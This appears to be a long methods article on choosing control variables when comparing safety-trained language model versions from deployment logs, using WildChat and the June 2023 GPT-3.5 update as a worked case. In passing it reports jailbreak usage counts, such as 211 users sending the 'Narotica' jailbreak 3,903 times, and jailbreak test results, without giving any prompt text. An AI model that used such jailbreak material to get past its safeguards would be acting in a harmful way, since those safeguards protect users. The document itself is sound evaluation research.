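# Choosing control variables when comparing safety-trained model versions from deployment logs

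## What a log comparison measures and how a control can distort it

A deployment log is a chatbot operator's record of the chatbot's conversations with real users. Developers and outside researchers use these logs to check whether a new version of a language model behaves more safely than the previous one. They usually count refusals, where the model declines a request, or harmful replies, where it gives something it should have withheld. A new version has often had extra safety training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests and handle delicate ones well, and researchers hope to see the effect in the logs. Test sets serve the same purpose, but logs contain requests from real users rather than prompts written for a test.

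In deployment logs, the old and new versions handle different requests from different users in different months. The gap between their raw refusal or harm rates therefore combines the version effect, which is the change in the rate caused by serving the new version instead of the old one, with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

Analysts usually try to correct for this by holding a variable fixed, which makes it a control variable. For example, they might compare only the medical questions in each log (subsetting), or reweight one log so that it has the same share of medical questions as the other. They can also use regression or matching. A well-chosen control removes some of the distortion, but a badly chosen one can add more or remove the effect the analyst wanted to measure.

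### What the log records

The public collection *WildChat* is a convenient example. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran a free chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models from April 2023 to May 2024, asked users for consent, and released about a million of the conversations. Each conversation comes with timestamps, the dated snapshot of the model that replied, the messages, a hashed IP address, the country and state, and request headers that show the browser and its languages. Two automatic classifiers labelled every message as toxic or not.

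Users needed no account, so Zhao and colleagues identified them by internet address and reconstructed conversations by matching the text, address and headers of single turns. The toxicity labels are even less reliable. One classifier flagged 8.12% of user messages and the other 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When the team checked by hand the messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so each classifier misses many toxic messages. A harm rate from a log therefore measures how often a grader labeled something harmful.

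A log comparison also needs a denominator. It can measure the share of replies that are harmful, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply, or the share of users who ever received one, and these rates can differ widely. *Strengthening ChatGPT Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among 0.07% of the users active in a week but in only 0.01% of messages. The choice of denominator can also change how two versions compare. If every reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with five replies has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one harmful reply, and a conversation with ten has a 9.6% chance. A new version that only makes conversations longer would therefore look worse per conversation but unchanged per reply.

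### What counts as the version

Safety training is rarely the only change in a release. The release may also bring new capabilities, a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before every conversation) and new filters on inputs or outputs. OpenAI credited its October 2025 update to ChatGPT with 65% fewer replies in recent production traffic that fell short of its standards for difficult mental health conversations. According to Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%*, the same update also sent sensitive exchanges to safer models, widened access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take a break.

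Routing also makes it harder to group replies by model. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* describes a router that passes the sensitive parts of a conversation to a different model from the one the user selected. An analyst who groups replies by the selected model attributes one model's behaviour to another. Grouping by the model that replied introduces a different bias, because the model that receives the sensitive conversations will show more failures for that reason alone. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that a plain comparison of logged results can make a larger model look worse if a router sends it the harder questions.

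A log can at best identify the combined effect of a new version and everything released with it. It identifies the effect of the safety training only if everything else stayed the same. For example, if an operator switches on an input filter on the day of the release, every conversation with the new version passes through the filter and none with the old version does. No control variable can then separate the effect of the model from that of the filter, because the log contains no pair of conversations that differ in the model and agree on the filter. Separating them requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. OpenAI made this kind of comparison in internal testing when it compared replies with and without "safety summaries", a later addition to ChatGPT for recognising risks that only become clear over time.

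A comparison between model versions also picks up other changes that happen around the launch, including some the operator did not choose. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, lists marketing campaigns, press coverage, customers hearing of the update, and seasonal swings in demand as things that tend to coincide with a launch. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) reports on a design platform that replaced its mix of models with a single newer one in the middle of a study. Server errors fell from 1.303% to 0.328% of tasks, but the paper does not treat the drop as a causal estimate of the upgrade's effect, because traffic and season had also changed.

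### When the raw rate points the wrong way

A small invented example shows the effect a shift in requests can have. Each prompt is either risky or ordinary, and the prompt mix is the share of prompts of each kind.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Risky prompts as a share of traffic | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful replies to risky prompts | 10% | 6% |
| Harmful replies to ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 0.5% |
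| Raw harm rate | 1.45% | 1.60% |
| Harm rate at the old prompt mix | 1.45% | 1.05% |

The old version's harm rate is 10% on risky prompts and 0.5% on ordinary ones. Risky prompts make up a tenth of its traffic, so its raw rate is 1.45%. The new version's harm rate is lower on risky prompts, at 6%, and the same on ordinary ones, but risky prompts make up a fifth of its traffic, so its raw rate is 1.60%. The raw rate rises only because the new version receives a larger share of risky prompts. Applying the old prompt mix to both versions gives 1.45% and 1.05%, a fall of 0.40 percentage points. Applying the new mix to both gives 2.40% and 1.60%, a fall of 0.80 points. Both differences are equally correct, but they describe different populations of prompts, so an analyst has to say which population the comparison uses.

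Whether the adjusted figure is the version effect depends on why the share of risky prompts doubled, which the table doesn't show. If a news story sent a new crowd of people to the chatbot, and they would have asked either version the same things, then the change in mix has nothing to do with the version and it is right to hold it constant. But if word got round that the new version was better at chemistry, and people brought it requests they would never have brought to the old one, then the extra risky prompts are a consequence of the release. In that case, serving the new version raised the harm rate by 0.15 points, and the fall of 0.40 is only the part of the effect that would remain if users had not reacted.

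*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) tracked the use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users barely changed their habits. Shifts across the whole population were about three times as large as those within a person's own history, and they came mostly from newcomers who differed from earlier adopters. User turnover unrelated to a new model version is therefore a credible default explanation when the mix of tasks changes between versions, but these findings do not rule out that the new version attracted the newcomers.

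### One diagram

The two stories differ in the direction of cause and effect, which a causal diagram represents with arrows from each cause to what it affects. The diagram below shows the first story, in which the version does not affect what people ask.

```
            ┌─────────────────────┐
            │                     ▼
date ──► version ──► refusal ──► harm
 │                      ▲         ▲
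 └──► kind of prompt ───┴─────────┘
```

The date affects which version a conversation gets, because the operator switched on a certain day, and it affects harm, because people ask for different things in different months. A common cause of the version and the outcome, like the date, is called a confounder. Users' preferences can also be confounders when users choose their own model, as Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) describe in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and also rate its summaries more highly, so the same taste affects both the choice and the score.

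A descendant of the version is any variable that the version affects, directly or through other variables. Refusal and harm are both descendants here. Refusal is also a mediator, a descendant through which the version changes the outcome, because a version that refuses more will do less harm. It is also a collider, a variable with two or more causes, because arrows enter it from both the version and the kind of prompt. In a larger diagram, conversation length could be a mediator too. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping People When They Need It Most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, so a version that lengthens conversations could do harm that way.

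The total effect of the version on harm includes the effects along all paths that follow arrows forward from version to harm, whether or not they pass through refusal. A direct effect is the part that remains when a named mediator is held fixed. Holding refusal fixed leaves the long upper arrow, which represents every improvement other than refusing, such as answering the question but leaving out the dangerous detail. The second story would add an arrow from version to kind of prompt. The kind of prompt would then be a descendant of the version and a mediator, so holding it fixed would remove part of the total effect.

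### The back-door criterion

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) sets out the rules for reading such a diagram. Two variables can be associated because one affects the other through a chain of mediators, or because they share a cause. Holding a mediator or the shared cause fixed blocks that path. A path through a collider, a variable that two others on the path both affect, carries no association by itself, but holding the collider fixed opens the path and creates an association between its causes.

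These rules lead to a test for control variables called the back-door criterion. A back-door path is a path between the version and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the version. A set of controls meets the criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains no descendant of the version. An analyst can then compare the versions' harm rates within groups that have the same control values, average the results using the same group shares for every version, and interpret the result as the total effect.

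In the diagram, every back-door path runs from the version to the date, then to the kind of prompt, and then to harm. Controlling for the date would block these paths in principle, but if the operator switched everybody over on one day, each date has conversations with only one version, so there is nothing to compare. The comparison needs overlap, meaning that either version could have served every kind of conversation being compared. *Regression and Causality* (Schomaker, 2020) calls this condition positivity and lists it among the assumptions needed before regression coefficients can be interpreted causally. The kind of prompt has overlap because both versions received risky and ordinary prompts. Controlling for it blocks the paths just as well, even though it doesn't cause the version, so the reweighting in the table was legitimate under the first story.

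A real log may not record enough to block every such path. Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and logged context suffice for routing. Jin and Syrgkanis are more pessimistic about logs in which users choose their model for hidden reasons. Their design identifies how well the models do from a small randomised experiment and fresh outputs from each model, and uses the log only afterwards to reduce the error of the estimate.

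A baseline variable is one whose value was fixed before the user encountered the version under study, so the version cannot have affected it. This makes baseline variables the natural candidates for controls, but Cinelli and colleagues show two ways that controlling for one can create or increase bias. The first involves a collider, a variable affected by two others. Suppose enthusiasm for new technology leads people both to try the new version early and to join an online forum, while an interest in breaking safeguards leads people both to join the forum and to provoke harmful replies. Forum membership is then both a baseline variable and a collider. The two traits become associated among forum members, so controlling for membership biases a comparison that was sound without it. The second involves a variable that influences which version a user gets and has no other link with harm, such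 as a randomly drawn rollout group. If hidden differences between users already distort the comparison, controlling for the rollout group removes variation in version assignment that is unrelated to those differences and leaves variation that is related to them, so in linear models the bias grows. In *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024) advise controlling for baseline variables that cause the version assignment, the outcome or both, but not for those that affect the outcome only through the assignment.

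### How a descendant removes the effect

The ban on descendants rules out controlling for refusal. This can seem arbitrary, because refusal has the properties many analysts look for in a control. It is in the log, differs between the versions and predicts harm better than almost anything else. In the earlier example, say the old version refuses 50% of risky prompts and the new one refuses 70%, and 20% of the answers either version does give to risky prompts are harmful. The old version then gives harmful answers to 10% of risky prompts (20% of the 50% it answers) and the new one to 6% (20% of the 30% it answers), which matches the earlier figures.

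Controlling for refusal makes the estimated effect exactly zero, even though one version cut harm on risky prompts by two fifths. Both versions do no harm on the prompts they refuse and do harm in 20% of replies to the prompts they don't, and ordinary prompts already showed no difference. The whole reduction came from refusing more often, which the comparison holds fixed.

Pearl (2015), in *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables*, traces where the algebra of adjustment goes wrong. A version's overall harm rate is the average of its rates within groups, weighted by each group's share under that version. For refusal, the old version refuses 50% of the time and the new one 70%, and weighting by these shares gives the correct harm rates of 10% and 6%. Adjustment instead uses the same shares for both versions. This is harmless when the version cannot change the shares, as with a baseline variable,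 but here the new version lowers harm only by refusing more often. Adjustment therefore gives both versions the same harm rate whatever common share is used. With a common refusal share of 60%, for example, both rates are 8%.

Controlling for a variable that only partly tracks refusal can still hide part of a safety improvement. Suppose a keyword detector flags 80% of refusals and no other replies. Per 100 risky prompts, the old version leaves 60 unflagged replies, 10 of them harmful, and the new version leaves 44, 6 of them harmful. The harmful rates among unflagged replies are 16.7% and 13.6%, and after averaging over a common share of detected refusals, the estimated effect is about −1.6 points. The true effect on risky prompts is −4 points, so the estimate misses more than half of the improvement, and the analyst would have no reason to suspect it.

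Zero is still the right answer if the question is whether the new version writes safer answers when it doesn't refuse. That question is about the direct effect with refusal held fixed, which is zero in this example. However, comparing only unrefused replies estimates this effect correctly only under a condition that real logs may well violate.

Suppose both versions receive the same 100 risky prompts. The old version answers 50 of them, 10 harmfully, so 20% of its answers are harmful. The new version refuses every prompt the old one refused and 20 more, and it answers the other 30 word for word as the old version did. If the 20 additional refusals remove 4 of the harmful answers, 6 in 30 remain, and the rate is still 20%. If they remove 8, 2 in 30 remain, or 6.7%, and the new version seems to write much safer answers. If they remove none, 10 in 30 remain, or 33%, and the new version seems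 to have become worse. The rate changes in the last two cases only because the new version answers a different set of prompts.

In the diagram, the severity of a prompt within the risky category affects both refusal and harm, and the log does not record it. Holding refusal fixed opens a path from the version through refusal to severity and on to harm. Cinelli and colleagues retell an example of this pattern from epidemiology. Infants of smokers die more often than infants of non-smokers, but among infants of low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. This reversal can occur even if smoking protects no one. A light infant whose mother does not smoke must be light for some other reason, such as a birth defect or malnutrition, which may be deadlier than smoking.

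Pearl summarized this as three requirements in a 2007 comment on the blog post *Back-door criterion and epidemiology*: the controls must block every spurious path, leave the forward paths alone, and create no new spurious paths. Controlling for a descendant of the version, such as refusal, fails the second requirement because refusal lies on a forward path. It can also fail the third because refusal has causes besides the version.

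Tribbia's simulation shows a related problem. Tribbia generated data on 100,000 artificial users with a known effect of model quality on their activity, and estimated each user's exposure to better quality from the tasks they used the model for. This method recovered 87% of the true effect with task shares recorded before the release, but only 62% with shares updated over time. Tribbia freezes the shares because people may move towards tasks at which the model has improved, so current shares already contain part of their response to the improvement. The size of the gap is specific to this simulation, but the same risk applies to any usage pattern an analyst measures after the switch.

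An analyst can also control for a descendant without entering it in any model. Chernozhukov and colleagues call controlling for post-treatment variables "almost always a bad idea" and warn that data collection can do this unnoticed, as when a study of education and wages includes only people with jobs. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the largest public release of the WildChat conversation logs contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic. If a harmful reply can trigger the flag, the release is selected on the outcome, and it is missing more conversations from a version that produced more such replies.

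### Exceptions to the ban

The criterion is stricter than it needs to be. Cinelli and colleagues point out that some descendants of the treatment are harmless to control for, and the more exact adjustment criterion allows for them. *When Listwise Deletion Works* (2026) restates that criterion for a single treatment as excluding the variables on a forward path from the treatment to the outcome, along with their descendants. For example, a new version may well change the operator's computing cost per reply, but if cost doesn't influence harm and shares no hidden cause with it, controlling for cost introduces no bias. Controlling for it has no benefit either, and can make the estimate less precise, because cost and version are correlated and little variation in version remains within each cost level.

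Controlling for a descendant of the model version can help when the log has already selected on a collider. Suppose the new version answers faster, impatient users abandon slow conversations, and the log keeps only finished ones. Suppose also that impatient users ask for riskier things. Speed and impatience then both affect whether a conversation enters the log, so the selection opens a path between version and harm. Speed is a descendant of the version, but if it doesn't itself affect harm, controlling for it blocks that path. Cinelli and colleagues show that this fully recovers the average effect in linear models, and otherwise helps to recover the effect among the logged conversations.

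Two further exceptions are narrower. Controlling for a consequence of the outcome, such as a complaint that a user files after a harmful reply, distorts the size of the effect but still allows a valid test of whether there is any effect, provided the version influences complaints only through harm. Controlling for a mediator does not allow this test, as the zero in the refusal example shows. Schomaker adds that a variable can be "post-treatment" in the sense that it takes its value after the release, without being a descendant of the release. If an operator releases by region, and some regions have school examinations that month, the examinations come after the switch and change what people ask, but the release did not cause them. They lie on a back-door path, so controlling for them is right.

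*Adjustment Criteria in Causal Diagrams* (2012) proves that, for an unselected log, a minimal valid set of controls, one from which nothing can be dropped without making it invalid, never contains a descendant of the treatment. If a valid set includes descendants of the version, the analyst can therefore drop them all and still have a valid set. Any argument for keeping one has to be based on how the log was selected, which means knowing which conversations never reached it and why.

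## WildChat and the June 2023 GPT-3.5 update: adjusting for prompts, users and dates

The WildChat logs span a model update, and Zhao and colleagues, who collected them, used them to make an early public claim about model safety. They tracked the share of user messages and of chatbot replies that their classifiers flagged as toxic. In April and May 2023, the share was higher for replies than for user messages. The share for replies then fell sharply, which the team attributed mainly to OpenAI's June 27 model update. Both versions of GPT-3.5 are long obsolete, but the problems with the claim recur in newer logs.

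Zhao and colleagues reported the trend in raw rates, without adjusting for the kind of request, the user, the language or the model family.

### What else changed that summer

OpenAI gave little reason to expect a large safety improvement. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), posted on June 13, told developers that general model names such as gpt-3.5-turbo would point to new snapshots from June 27. It presented the new GPT-3.5 as better at calling outside functions and following the system message. A note added in July lists refusal behaviour among the things OpenAI tries to improve in new versions generally, but doesn't say that this update changed it. This is only weak evidence against a large improvement, since companies don't announce everything they change.

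The timing is also imprecise. The switch came on June 27, so it could have affected only the last four days of the month. If June's rate had already fallen, most of that fall had another cause. An analyst can check this day by day using WildChat's timestamps.

At about the same time, WildChat also lost one of its two model families, as its GPT-4 service had no traffic from July to October 2023. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, labelled refusals in WildChat by model snapshot. When the opening message fell in the riskiest tenth of a common scale, the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 refused 11% of the time and the June snapshot of GPT-3.5 refused 39%. Losing the more permissive model could therefore have lowered the overall share of toxic replies even if GPT-3.5 had stayed the same. Comparing GPT-3.5 snapshots only with each other removes this problem.

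A small group of users may also have caused the drop in toxic replies. Zhao and colleagues found a few hundred people sending thousands of copied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. For example, 211 users sent one called "Narotica" 3,903 times, about 18 times each. If some of these people lost interest over the summer, toxic replies would have fallen even if the model hadn't changed.

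Ordinary requests changed too. In a later edition of WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson found that text generation rose from 22.8% to 55.3% of tasks between spring 2023 and August 2024, while simple lookups fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. Refusal rates can also change substantially without a model update. In Kireyev's sample of risky opening messages, the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4-Turbo refused 8.4% of requests in its first month and 25.4% in March 2024, although OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect a dated snapshot's outputs. Kireyev attributes the drift to changes in the opening messages, because adding the date to a predictive model that already used their content barely improved its predictions of refusal. An analyst who believed that OpenAI had updated the model that winter would have attributed the 17-point rise to the update.

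Sending the same prompts to both versions avoids these problems. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June snapshots 100 sensitive questions and counted direct answers. GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June. With a popular jailbreak added to each question, it answered 100 in March and 96 in June. GPT-4 became stricter, with direct answers falling from 21 to 5 on the plain questions and from 78 to 31 with the jailbreak, but WildChat has no GPT-4 traffic from the months after the switch.

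The GPT-3.5 results differ by only a few answers, which could be chance. Chen and colleagues also tried only one jailbreak, and the update may have worked better against those WildChat users preferred. Still, their test is much better controlled than the monthly trend, and it shows no sign that GPT-3.5 became much stricter. The claim that the update caused most of the fall is unproven, and this evidence makes it doubtful.

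### Baseline variables in the log

An analyst with only the log can still improve on the raw trend by controlling for baseline variables. The user's first message is the most useful of these because it strongly affects the reply and comes before any model output in that conversation.

Adjusting for the prompt requires a fairly detailed description of each message. Kireyev used a moderation score, which rates how risky a text is, and an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Matching on the score alone paired a request for code to destroy the world with an exam question about a facial nerve, because both scored about 0.012. The embedding separates these two messages and also helps identify near-copies of the same jailbreak, which can then be put in their own group.

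The first message is a baseline variable only in a user's first conversation with the new version. Someone returning for a second conversation may open it differently because of how the first one went, so the safest sample keeps only each user's first conversation after the switch. This discards relatively little data, since Hicke and Tomlinson had 2.52 million conversations from 1.83 million internet addresses after cleaning, or about 1.4 per address.

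It can also help to control for a user's history, such as the share of their earlier conversations that contained a jailbreak. The analyst should measure this history as of June 26, before the new version could affect it, and put people without a history in a separate group. However, WildChat identifies users poorly, and the history attached to a shared IP address may combine hundreds of people's conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks, which accounted for 677,000 conversations.

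Language and country are easier to add as controls. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) note in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* that safeguards often depend on language, so a shift from English to Russian traffic could change the refusal rate even if the model stayed the same. The analyst should use the language of the first message, since users may switch languages in response to a refusal.

### Standardisation, regression and weighting

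There are three common ways to adjust for the chosen controls. An invented example shows how they relate. It has 10,000 conversations per version and one control, whether the first message is a copied jailbreak.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations opening with a copied jailbreak | 1,000 | 200 |
| Of these, with a toxic reply | 600 (60%) | 110 (55%) |
| Other conversations | 9,000 | 9,800 |
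| Of these, with a toxic reply | 180 (2%) | 196 (2%) |
| Raw rate of toxic replies | 7.80% | 3.06% |

The raw rate falls by 4.74 points, although the new version is only slightly better on jailbreaks and no better on anything else.

Standardisation is the calculation used earlier for risky and ordinary prompts, which gives both versions the same mix. Written for any set of groups, or strata, it is:

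```
effect = Σ_s  w_s × (new rate in stratum s − old rate in stratum s)
```

Each weight w_s is stratum s's share of the population the analyst cares about. With the old version's mix as weights, the effect is 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.5 points. The other 4.24 points of the raw fall occurred because jailbreak senders disappeared.

Al Hasan and Biswas used this formula in an audit of 21 open models to test whether models refuse prompts about some demographic groups more than others. Some groups appear more often in the toxic part of the test data, which raises their raw refusal rates. Giving every group the same mix of toxic and benign prompts changed the rates by up to 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 points for Teuken, so the mix of prompts distorts raw refusal rates even in curated test sets. The audit compares groups of prompts rather than model versions, and its figures don't indicate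 how large the distortion would be in a deployment log.

Regression does the same job when there are too many controls to form strata. It has to let the version effect differ between strata, which requires interaction terms:

```
toxic reply = a + b·new + Σ_s c_s·stratum_s + Σ_s d_s·(new × stratum_s)
effect = b + Σ_s w_s·d_s
```

The variable new is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, and the sums leave out one reference stratum. With ordinary conversations as the reference, b is 0 and d is −5 points for jailbreaks, which again gives an effect of −0.5 points at the old mix. Many analysts leave out the interactions and read the effect from b alone. Here that gives −0.17 points, which is not the effect at either version's mix. A regression without the interactions gives most weight to large strata in which the two versions have similar numbers of conversations, regardless of which population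 the analyst is interested in.

Inverse-propensity weighting models the version instead of the outcome. The propensity e(x) is the probability that a conversation with baseline values x got the new version. To give the new log the old mix, each new conversation receives a weight:

```
weight = (1 − e(x)) / e(x)
effect = weighted toxic rate, new − raw toxic rate, old
```

The propensity e(x) is 200/1,200 for jailbreaks, so each new jailbreak conversation gets a weight of 5. For other conversations it is 9,800/18,800, which gives a weight of 0.92. The new version's weighted rate is 7.3%, again 0.5 percentage points below the old version's 7.8%. For an average over both logs together, the weights are 1/e(x) for new conversations and 1/(1 − e(x)) for old ones.

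Kireyev combines the last two methods by predicting each outcome with a regression, then correcting the regression with its weighted prediction errors. In large samples, the result is right if either the regression or the propensity model is right. None of these methods adjusts for a confounder that the log doesn't record, and Kireyev points out that agreement between them isn't evidence that no such confounder exists.

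### Overlap and the calendar

All three formulas need overlap. If only two jailbreaks had reached the new version in the example, each would have counted 500 times, and the result would have depended on two replies. Kireyev limits this problem by keeping propensities between 0.02 and 0.98, and as a check drops every conversation outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. For a Llama 2 model that refused 68% of risky prompts, leaving few answered ones to compare, this check changed the estimated effect of refusals on users from −24.5 to −18.0 points. Dropping conversations also narrows the estimate to those that could plausibly have fallen into either comparison group.

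Calendar time is the extreme case when an operator switches everyone at once, because no date has both versions. The propensity is 1 on every day after the switch, so every conversation from then on gets a weight of zero. A regression with a straight-line time trend still produces an estimate, because it extends the old version's trend into July and treats any departure from it as the version effect. That estimate is reliable only if the trend would have continued without the switch.

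A narrower window reduces the risk of mistaking other changes for the effect of the update. An analyst could compare GPT-3.5 conversations from the two weeks on either side of June 27, adjust for the first message, and assume that nothing else relevant changed abruptly that day. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), WildChat has 1,039,785 conversations from April 9, 2023 to May 1, 2024, or about 2,700 a day on average across its models. Repeating the comparison around dates without an update would show how large a difference arises without one.

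It is better to have both versions running on the same days. This was possible in 2023 because OpenAI kept the March snapshots available to developers who requested them by their dated names. WildChat has some overlap for later models. By Kireyev's count, the November snapshot of GPT-4-Turbo appears from November 2023 to March 2024, and its January successor appears from January to May. They refused 42% and 26% of the riskiest tenth of opening messages, respectively. But these rates cover each snapshot's whole period, and the November snapshot's overall refusal rate tripled over that snapshot's period. A fairer comparison would use only the shared dates. *Worth the Wait?* similarly checks a result about response times by comparing models that WildChat users talked to in the same clock hour.

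Such comparisons need the dated snapshot, because the model behind a general name can change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Counting users rather than conversations

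The 3,903 copies of "Narotica" came from 211 people, so they are not independent pieces of evidence about the model. If a few of those people had stopped, the logs would have contained hundreds fewer conversations. Ordinary standard errors treat every conversation as independent, which makes the result look far more certain than it is. Standard errors clustered by user allow for similarities between conversations from the same person.

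Clustering standard errors by user can make a very large difference. In Kireyev's data on the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, 29,936 conversations came from 10,130 users, and clustering by user multiplied one standard error by 6.55. The resulting precision is what about 700 independent conversations would give. The interval around an estimate of +8.2 points widened from between +6.0 and +10.3 to between −5.9 and +22.2.

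Different users can also send the same text, so clustering by near-identical prompt is also worthwhile. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that filtering out repeated wording left 247,830 of about a million English conversations in WildChat-4.8M, the later and larger edition. Neither kind of clustering helps with an event that affects all users in the same week as the update, because the log contains only one such week.

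### When a baseline variable does harm

In Cinelli and colleagues' forum example, controlling for membership links two unrelated traits. This is called M-bias, after the shape of its diagram. Controlling for a user's number of earlier conversations could cause the same problem in WildChat. Suppose students use the free chatbot for coursework until term ends in June, so they mostly use the old version, while other people use it for explicit role-play all year. The two habits are unrelated, and only role-play leads to toxic replies, but both raise a user's count of earlier conversations.

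The comparison is sound without any control. But among users with a high count, non-students are more likely than students to be role-players, and fewer of the new version's users are students. Controlling for the count therefore makes the new version look worse than it is.

The size of the bias depends on four links: from student to version (a), from student to count (b), from role-play to count (c) and from role-play to toxic replies (d). In a linear model with every variable scaled to a variance of 1 and no true version effect, its absolute size is:

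```
abcd / (1 − a²b²)
```

If all four links have strength 0.3, the bias is 0.008 standard deviations, and if they have strength 0.5, it is 0.067. M-bias is therefore usually a smaller problem than leaving out a real confounder. Here the analyst can also avoid it by controlling for the topics of the earlier conversations, which measures role-play directly and blocks the path.

Bias amplification, the danger in controlling for a rollout group, can be much larger. Suppose a hidden trait affects which version a user gets with strength u and affects harm with strength q. On the same scale, the bias in the estimated version effect is uq without a control. Controlling for a variable that influences the version with strength z, but has no other connection to harm, changes it to:

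```
uq / (1 − z²)
```

If that variable explains 80% of the variation in version, the bias becomes five times as large. The date of a conversation often explains more. After June 27, 2023, a developer's log might contain the old GPT-3.5 only because some customers had asked for the March snapshot by name. Comparing versions within the same week then means comparing these customers with everyone else, and they may have kept the old model because it refused less.

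The date is also a confounder, so dropping it lets seasonal shifts in requests bias the comparison again. Whether dropping the date is worse than keeping it depends on why those customers stayed with the old version, which the log may not record.

### First user message or all user messages

Users write their later messages after reading the model's replies, so those messages are descendants of the model version. A study of the June update that controls for the toxicity of everything the user wrote would therefore be controlling for something the version can affect, even though this seems more thorough than using only the first message.

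Suppose each version receives 1,000 conversations, of which 100 open with a toxic message and 900 with a clean one. The old version gives a toxic reply in 60 of the conversations with a toxic opening and 45 of those with a clean one, and the new version in 40 and 18. The overall rate of toxic replies falls from 10.5% to 5.8%. Controlling for the first message gives the correct effect of −4.7 points.

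Now suppose that users who opened politely and got a toxic reply respond with a toxic message, and that 15 more users under each version send a toxic message unprompted. There are then 160 conversations with at least one toxic user message for the old version and 133 for the new one, and they contain all the toxic replies. The toxic-reply rate in these conversations falls from 65.6% to 43.6%. Averaged over both logs, the estimated effect is −3.2 points, so controlling for toxic user messages hides almost a third of the improvement.

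The error can also go the other way. If 60 more users retry in cruder language after the new version refuses, that version's group grows to 193 conversations and the estimate becomes −6.3 points. The true effect is −4.7 points in both cases. Kireyev found that such retries are common, so this is a realistic danger.

The same problem affects Zhao and colleagues' comparison of toxic replies with toxic user messages. Their toxicity rate for user messages covers every turn, so it can't measure what people would have asked either version.

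The toxicity label of the first message is a safe but incomplete control. The classifiers miss many toxic messages, and some users open with a harmless request and escalate later. If the share of such users changed over the summer, adjusting for the label would leave some of the confounding. The full text of the opening message gives the analyst more information, since a role-play template can be recognisable even when none of its sentences is toxic.

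### A release filtered on the outcome

Anyone repeating this analysis on the public edition of WildChat-4.8M would also lack most of the conversations a study of harm needs, because that edition leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. The filter removed 1.54 million conversations, about a third of the log, and left 3.20 million.

Suppose the old version gives a harmful reply in 10 of every 100 conversations and the new one in 6, and the filter removes 90% of the harmful conversations. The old version is left with 1 harmful conversation among 91, or 1.10%, and the new one with 0.6 among 94.6, or 0.63%. The filtered data still show a decrease, but it is less than half a percentage point instead of 4 points.

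If the new version's harmful replies are more subtle, the filter may catch only 80% of them. Then 1.2 harmful conversations remain among 95.2, or 1.26%, and the new version looks worse than the old one. The harm rate in the filtered data depends heavily on what the filter missed. Controlling for the first message doesn't fix this, because the removed conversations differ from the remaining ones in the outcome being measured.

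Removing conversations because of their first message would be much less harmful than using a filter whose result can depend on the model's reply. Both versions would lose the same kinds of conversation, so the comparison would still be valid for the requests that remained.

Researchers sometimes add such a filter themselves. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* excluded conversations with an immediate refusal, along with those labelled adversarial or explicit, before drawing a sample of 100,000. That suits a study of failures in ordinary use, but the sample is unsuitable for comparing refusal rates between versions, since a version that refused more would have lost more conversations. Kireyev instead used the full edition of WildChat-4.8M, which requires an access request and keeps the flagged conversations.

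## Safe completions and length adjustment: features of the reply as controls

Every feature of a reply is a descendant of the model version, including its length, its formatting and whether it breaks a safety policy. Analysts often hold such features fixed anyway, for example by reporting a figure only for unsafe replies or by adding reply length to a regression. This can be reasonable when the feature distorts the measurement, but it causes problems when the feature is part of what safety training changed. OpenAI's safe-completion training is a good test case because its purpose was to change what replies contain.

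### From refusals to safe completions

Earlier ChatGPT models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how fragile this was with two requests for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's refusal-trained model o3 calculated the current and listed components when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused in a single sentence when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

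Safe-completion training instead rewards the most helpful reply that stays within the safety policy. The model first learns from examples of full answers, high-level answers that leave out operational detail, and refusals that give a reason and suggest alternatives. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes replies and learns from a score for each one:

```
reward = helpfulness × safety
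```

Both factors run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for a reply within the policy, 0 for a severe violation and in between for a minor one. A reply can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful, safe alternative. Detailed instructions for a weapon therefore earn nothing, however useful, and a bare refusal earns little, though it is safe.

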